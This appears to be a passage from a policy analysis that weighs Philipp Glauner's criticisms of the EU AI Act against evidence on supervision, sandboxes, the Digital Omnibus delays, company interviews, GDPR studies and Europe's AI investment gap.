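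Hacker's practical argument is better than his legal one. Glauner wants to keep data protection authorities out for the sake of competitiveness, but police forces that monitor demonstrators or try to predict crimes don't compete in a market. The authorities also have years of experience protecting fundamental rights against the state. Hacker described many of their staff as pragmatic and mentioned that the vice-president of the Bavarian authority is a computer scientist. Many other member states have made their data protection authorities responsible for these fields.

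Glauner's worry about differing interpretations is still valid, and Hacker conceded that Germany's many data protection authorities would fragment supervision considerably. Supervision in Germany is partly fragmented anyway, since each state supervises the AI systems that its own schools, police and courts use.

For the security agencies, Glauner wants supervisors to also consult ZITiS, the federal office for information technology in the security sector, and an office for assessing algorithms that is planned there. He complains that the budget contains no separate money for the new office. Because ZITiS develops technical tools for the police and the domestic intelligence service, it will know the systems well but is hardly a neutral judge of whether the police should use them.

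### Sandboxes

The German law also requires the Network Agency to run at least one regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2026. Glauner expects little from it. He argues in his statement that sandboxes in other countries have often had only a limited effect. Participants still have to meet the Act's requirements, and the authorities only refrain from imposing penalties, so many start-ups get little benefit for a lot of effort.

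Article 57 confirms his main point. Participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith do not face fines under the Act, but its requirements still apply and they remain liable for damage to third parties. He leaves out two benefits. The authority writes a final report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. Article 59 also lets participants reuse personal data from other sources, under strict conditions, if they are developing a system in the public interest, such as one that detects diseases. A medical start-up that lacks data might value this more than the protection from fines.

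Kilian sees a different obstacle in companies' fear of attracting the supervisor's attention too early, which partly explains why their use of financial technology sandboxes has varied so much from country to country. He therefore wants a separate team to run the German sandbox and would measure its success by the number of companies that complete the programme, not by the violations it finds.

Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox. They submit a plan, and if the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved.

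### When the high-risk duties apply

In 2021, Glauner made his most drastic forecast, that the regulation would make AI in safety-critical fields such as healthcare almost impossible. A company whose software looks for tumours in X-ray images, for example, already needs certification under the EU's medical device regulation, and a notified body, an independent testing organisation, has to examine the product. Because this examination is required, the software also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The company will have to manage risks, check its training data, keep logs and make sure that a human can oversee the system.

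None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus for AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
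| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems sold before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The forecast therefore remains untested in December 2026. Companies have to prepare, and some may already be avoiding medical AI in anticipation, but the duties themselves cannot have stopped anyone yet. Even in 2028 they will not affect every product. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it may keep selling that model until the design changes significantly. This exemption is less generous for software than for a machine that stays the same for ten years.

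The EU's reasons for the delay partly support Glauner. In the preamble, the EU acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", but attributes it to delays with the standards and national authorities, not to the requirements. At the 2026 briefing, Wendehorst said that lobbying by large companies had played some part, but the original dates had become unreasonable for industry, including European firms. National authorities have had their enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes, so companies already have to follow the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

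It is also unclear how many systems the high-risk duties will cover. Kilian cites surveys, one of them from his own association, suggesting that 20 to 40% of the AI systems in companies could be high-risk. If the figures are roughly right, the burden that concerns Glauner would extend well beyond a few dangerous products.

### What companies report

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) provide more direct evidence in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting between 38 and 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They spoke to start-ups, large companies and civil society groups, in fields from banking and healthcare to car making. Two researchers then sorted the answers into themes drawn from the material itself.

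The researchers picked participants for variety, so the study can show what problems exist but not how common they are. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. Companies also have an interest in describing rules as a burden. Even so, participants were cautiously positive overall. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Empion, a recruitment start-up in a high-risk field, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible".

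Overlapping laws were "one central thread" of the criticism. SAP expected to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law. BMW pointed out that the AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and the German rules on banks' risk management at about 90%.

That figure supports Glauner's complaint about double regulation, since a bank may have to document the same work twice. But it also weakens his forecast, because the Act can hardly make a bank's AI impossible if the bank already does nine tenths of what the Act requires.

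Healthcare companies gave similar answers. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the software company Tiplu, said that the medical device regulation already implies much of what the AI Act spells out. She wanted the notified body to extend its existing checklist, and said that separate assessments would be extremely burdensome, though Tiplu could probably manage them. Julia Hoxha of Zana Technologies added that the medical device regulation had itself moved most digital health products into higher risk classes, where they need a notified body, so this burden comes from the kind of sectoral law Glauner prefers.

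The study also contains an example of the contradictory requirements he predicted. Medical device law requires clinical evidence before a product receives the CE mark, which allows its sale in the EU, but the AI Act seems to require the mark before the clinical evaluation.

Companies also criticised the Act itself for vague risk classes, unclear responsibilities between suppliers and customers, and costs that weigh most on small firms. Other themes include sceptical investors, deliberate non-compliance, and companies avoiding AI or high-risk products. This last theme matches Glauner's account of fear. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, blamed industry for part of the delay and found it somewhat hypocritical to then use the delay to reopen the whole debate.

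Hacker and colleagues conclude that the EU should clarify and disentangle its rules without weakening them. They recommend a more sectoral approach to high-risk systems and a separate EU law on AI in employment. Glauner's principle would require a similar law on hiring, but not one specific to AI.

### What the Omnibus changed

Besides setting new dates, the Omnibus relaxes the rules in many small ways. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. All small and medium-sized firms, not just the very smallest, may use a simpler form of quality management. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Companies may also use sensitive personal data to look for discrimination in AI systems of any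 risk class, if there is no other way to do it and they follow strict safeguards. Interviewees in the Bertelsmann study had asked for clarity on the conflict between such checks and data protection law.

The Omnibus also banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The EU sided with Hacker over Glauner, who preferred to rely on general criminal law. Member states can still prosecute the same conduct under their own criminal law.

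For machinery, the European Union adopted Glauner's approach almost entirely. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two groups. For products in Section A, a manufacturer has to follow both the product law and the AI Act. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU writes the high-risk requirements into the product law instead. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and calls this a "sectoral approach". Manufacturers will have one rulebook instead of two, but their duties will stay much the same, because the Commission has to add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028.

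Medical devices stayed in Section A, and the Omnibus offers a weaker remedy for them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because product law already provides equivalent protection. The maker of the tumour software will then have a year to determine how much work it must still duplicate.

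## Europe's standing in AI

In his paper on the 2021 draft, Glauner predicted that overregulation would keep European companies from reaching or holding a leading position in AI, and that their American and Chinese competitors would gain from it. He expected Chinese companies in particular to push European ones out of the market or buy them up, in every sector, in the medium term.

The cost of compliance does not shrink with the size of the company. The large American cloud providers have the staff and money to comply, and they can pay a fine or avoid it through long, complicated court cases. If the paperwork for one product cost €300,000, it would take up a tenth of the yearly revenue of a start-up with sales of €3 million, while Google would hardly notice it. Companies in the Bertelsmann interviews also said that costs weigh most on small firms.

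The point about fines is weaker, because the AI Act ties its maximum fines to turnover and sets lower ceilings for most breaches by small firms. The heaviest duties for general-purpose models also apply only above a computing threshold that few European developers have reached. However, *The European Union AI Act* (2024), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that strict rules for large models may confine small developers to smaller models, where they avoid these duties but stay far from the technological frontier.

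American companies have another advantage, which Glauner does not mention, because they can stay out of the European market. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post from September 2025, describes an American entrepreneur whose software adapts school lessons to each child, and who would not enter Europe because the Act treats such software as high-risk. An American firm can grow at home first, while a European founder with the same idea has to comply from the first local customer. On the other hand, the rule has kept an American competitor out of Europe.

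### The comparison with the GDPR

Glauner's evidence for the forecast is the GDPR, which the EU passed in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. He writes that one of its goals was to limit the power of US cloud providers and strengthen European companies, and that exactly the opposite happened. His source is a Bloomberg opinion column from November 2018, when the law had applied for six months. But the goals stated in Article 1 of the GDPR are to protect people's data and to let it move freely within the EU. Still, economists have since tested the effect he describes, and much of what they found supports him.

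Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supply their advertising or visitor-statistics tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep big suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

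*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concludes that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) uses records from a large cloud provider to estimate that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive for European firms. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, has cited that figure in calling for reform.

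The AI Act may have smaller effects than the GDPR, because the GDPR covers almost every company, while most of the Act's burden falls on a minority of systems. But it could easily increase market concentration as the GDPR did. A hospital that is unsure about the law will prefer an AI supplier with a well-known name and a large legal department.

At the Science Media Center briefing in 2026, Glauner drew another parallel, saying that Germany tends to be more papal than the pope while some small member states practically ignore the GDPR. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025) makes the related criticism that differing interpretations kept the GDPR from creating a single market and that the AI Act risks the same.

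Even lawyers who defend the Act see data protection law as an obstacle. Hacker said at the briefing that it is not easy to train AI in the EU with legal certainty, although medical AI needs health data. Wendehorst welcomed the EU's willingness to amend the GDPR but also wanted stricter rules for large companies that process high-risk data.

### Where Germany ranks

By early 2026, Glauner's account of Germany had become more mixed. He complained at the briefing that Germans are world champions at talking everything down. According to studies he had done with partners, Germany ranks about fifth worldwide by number of companies that develop AI, and in some cases seventh for research, innovation and number of experts. He did not name the studies.

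Glauner coordinated and co-wrote a study of AI companies for the International Finance Forum (IFF), which has its office in Beijing. The study, produced with the data company Deep Knowledge Group, counted about 55,000 AI companies in the world's 100 largest economies as of October 2024. Germany came seventh with 1,888, behind the United States, India, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and China. Relative to population, it came seventeenth, with 22.7 companies per million people against 61.2 in the United States. Later parts of the series were to cover research and human capital.

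The count depends heavily on how an AI company is defined. IFF included any company whose products or services involve AI, and established hardware and cloud suppliers, so Nvidia and a three-person consultancy count equally. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *German AI Startup Landscape (2025)* (2025), which covers only start-ups, lists 935, up 36% in a year. *Germany Rises Up AI Startup Rankings*, from the German trade promotion agency GTAI, reports another seventh place for Germany in 2024, this time ahead of China, so the ranking clearly does not measure who builds the best models.

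Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University, ranks Germany fifth in the world by the number of AI companies that received significant private funding for the first time in 2025. Glauner's ranking is therefore defensible, but Germany had 92 such companies, while the United States, in first place, had 1,953.

Glauner also objects to judging a country by its large language models, since AI is much more than that. His examples are medium-sized German firms that build AI into their products, even coffee machines, and AITAD, a start-up in Offenburg that develops and makes AI chips locally. His view is supported by a study published by EFI (2026), the expert commission that advises the German government on research and innovation, which found that AI in Germany and France is more often part of existing companies than in Britain and the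 United States. Venture capital statistics do not include AI work that a machine maker pays for out of its own revenue.

*AI race*, an analysis by the German research firm Prognos, found that young German AI companies hardly appear among the producers of publications, models and patents. A country that makes good products can also still depend on foreign AI. For example, a manufacturer that wants customers to be able to talk to its coffee machine will probably use a language model from the United States or China.

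### How large the gap is

The figures for 2025 from Stanford HAI show how far behind Europe is in large models and in private investment.

| | Notable models | Private AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | $285.9 billion |
| China | 30 | $12.4 billion |
| South Korea | 5 | $1.8 billion |
| Europe, including the UK | 2 | $20.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | 1 | $5.9 billion |
| France | 1 | $4.4 billion |
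| Germany | 0 | $3.9 billion |

The EU produced one notable model in 2025, and private investors put at most about $15 billion into its AI companies. The research group Epoch AI selects notable models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation, so its list doesn't cover every model. The investment figures exclude state money, which matters most for China, where government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

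The United States has nearly three times as many AI companies per inhabitant as Germany by the IFF count, but about 18 times as much private investment per inhabitant. A few very large deals account for much of the difference in investment. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March 2025, almost twice what all European AI companies received that year. The gap is also growing, since investment rose by 160% in the United States and by 7% in Europe.

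The gap in large models predates the AI Act's duties, so they cannot have caused it. Bruegel noted in early 2024 that the EU had no very large models. Silicon Continent reports 40 large models for the United States in 2024, 15 for China and three for the EU. The duties for new models only began in August 2025. Developers may have anticipated them, but they could hardly have done so before ChatGPT, because the 2021 draft did not cover such models. If an EU law held European developers back in those years, it was more plausibly the GDPR.

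### Regulation, capital or the market

Silicon Continent nevertheless expects the two laws together to make Europe miss the transformation that AI brings. The post argues that because the EU has little money of its own, its officials make their careers by passing laws and have no reason to repeal them. It also quotes Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission and now doubts whether anyone should regulate AI technology at all. He thinks "it would have been better to close specific legal gaps". Glauner has said much the same since 2021, though the criticism carries more weight coming from the Act's lead drafter.

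Wendehorst rejects the picture of the Act as a monster that prevents AI development. At the briefing, she spoke of a communication disaster. The Commission wanted a lean, clear law that would not become a second GDPR, but the public came to see it as the opposite. If she is right, some companies avoid AI because of the law's reputation, and shortening the text alone will not persuade them to return to it. She also thought it too early to judge how the Act works in practice.

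Meyers cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent contribute much more to its weak growth than regulation does. But Meyers also notes that technology companies have sometimes delayed AI features in Europe, partly because of the Act.

According to The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models*, the German expert commission EFI uses its 2026 report to criticise a lack of computing power, a divided single market, and a GDPR that slows European developers while American models operate freely in the EU. In its *Jahresgutachten 2026* (2026), the commission asks for infrastructure, research funding, and rules that favour innovation.

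Glauner's study for IFF is closer to Bradford's view than to his 2021 paper. In it, he attributes the American lead mainly to technology, capital and talent, along with a large domestic market and stock exchanges where investors can sell their shares, and does not list light regulation as a cause.

### Venture capital and energy

Glauner told the briefing that many German start-ups go to the United States, partly because of regulation and partly because venture capital is easier to raise there. Venture capitalists accept years of losses in return for a share in a company that may grow fast. He said a consultancy like his own can fund itself from its profits, but firms in China, the United States and Britain would overtake a high-tech company that tried to grow that way.

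Glauner thinks Germany has enough money but invests it in the wrong places. German insurers manage trillions, but the law bars them from investing in venture capital, which he said the head of Allianz would like to do. Glauner would relax the rules because the expected return is clearly higher than on government bonds.

The law is less strict than he suggests. The EU's insurance rules, known as Solvency II, contain no general ban on venture capital, and Allianz invests in young technology companies through its investment arm, Allianz X. But the rules make such investments expensive. Under the standard formula, an insurer that puts €100 into unlisted shares needs roughly €49 of its own capital to cover possible losses, before any allowance for diversification. It needs €22 for certain long-term holdings and nothing for the default risk of a German government bond.

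In practice, Glauner's reform would therefore have to lower these requirements. Shifting even 1% of one trillion euros would provide €10 billion, more than twice what private investors put into German AI companies in 2025, though the insurers would spread that money over many industries and years. They would also have to weigh the higher expected return against the risk, because most start-ups fail and a life insurer owes its customers guaranteed sums.

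Higher energy costs, his other explanation, add relatively little to the cost of training a model. At the rough prices used earlier for Llama 3.1, renting the chips to train a model of that size would cost about $53 million. Including cooling, they would use about 37 million kilowatt-hours. If electricity cost ten cents more per kilowatt-hour in Germany than in the United States, that would add less than $4 million. The difference matters more for data centres that serve millions of users around the clock, and companies cannot build these without a grid connection.

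### A CERN for AI and the Bavarian model

In 2021 Glauner also proposed public spending on AI. He criticised the Commission's 2020 AI white paper for never mentioning China and for planning investments that were negligible compared with China's. He wanted a top European research institution for AI modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share machines that none of them could easily afford alone.

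The CERN model suits AI research that needs expensive computers. But CERN has no commercial rivals, while an AI centre would compete with American companies for its staff and would have to replace its chips every few years. It would also need more money than Europe has usually spent. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* puts European public contracts for AI at about $3.7 billion for 2013 to 2024, or some $300 million a year, which is about a quarter of CERN's annual budget. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, which the Commission's president compared to a CERN for AI.

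Glauner wanted a European programme of broad AI training, modelled on the Hightech Agenda of his home state, Bavaria. The agenda pays for AI degree programmes, AI centres in rural areas and joint projects between universities and companies. His example was a production-planning project between a start-up and his own university, so he was recommending a programme that benefits his employer. He gave no results, and it is hard to say how much the programme has achieved. The idea does fit his view of German strengths, since a medium-sized manufacturer needs engineers who can use AI more than it needs its own language model.

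### Evidence that could separate the causes

In his March 2026 statement, Glauner wrote that innovative companies sometimes move their development to less regulated regions, but he gave no figures. Such moves are weak evidence about the AI Act's effects, because the Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. A Munich start-up that moves to California still has to comply if it wants to keep its German customers, but it does get closer to American investors. Researchers could record when start-ups leave and where they sell afterwards. If most leave shortly before a large American funding round and continue selling in Europe, access to capital is a more likely reason than regulation. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found that over 90% of the start-ups on its previous list were still there in 2025, though the few that left may have been the most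 ambitious.

Prognos found that Finland and Ireland attract far more AI investment per inhabitant than Germany, although the same EU laws apply in all three countries. Those laws alone therefore cannot explain why Germany is behind.

Regulation can deter investors. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that investment in EU technology start-ups fell relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. Regulation may therefore cause some of the capital shortage that Glauner lists alongside it.

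Britain is the best comparison for the AI Act because it kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU but has no such act. The Act's high-risk duties will begin to apply to recruitment software in the EU in December 2027. If the duties do serious harm, EU recruitment start-ups should fall behind both British ones and EU start-ups in fields without these duties. If capital or energy is the main problem, they should do no worse than EU start-ups in those other fields. An earlier test is possible because the EU postponed the duties in July 2026 through the Omnibus. If fear of the duties was keeping investors away, funding for recruitment start-ups should have increased after the postponement.
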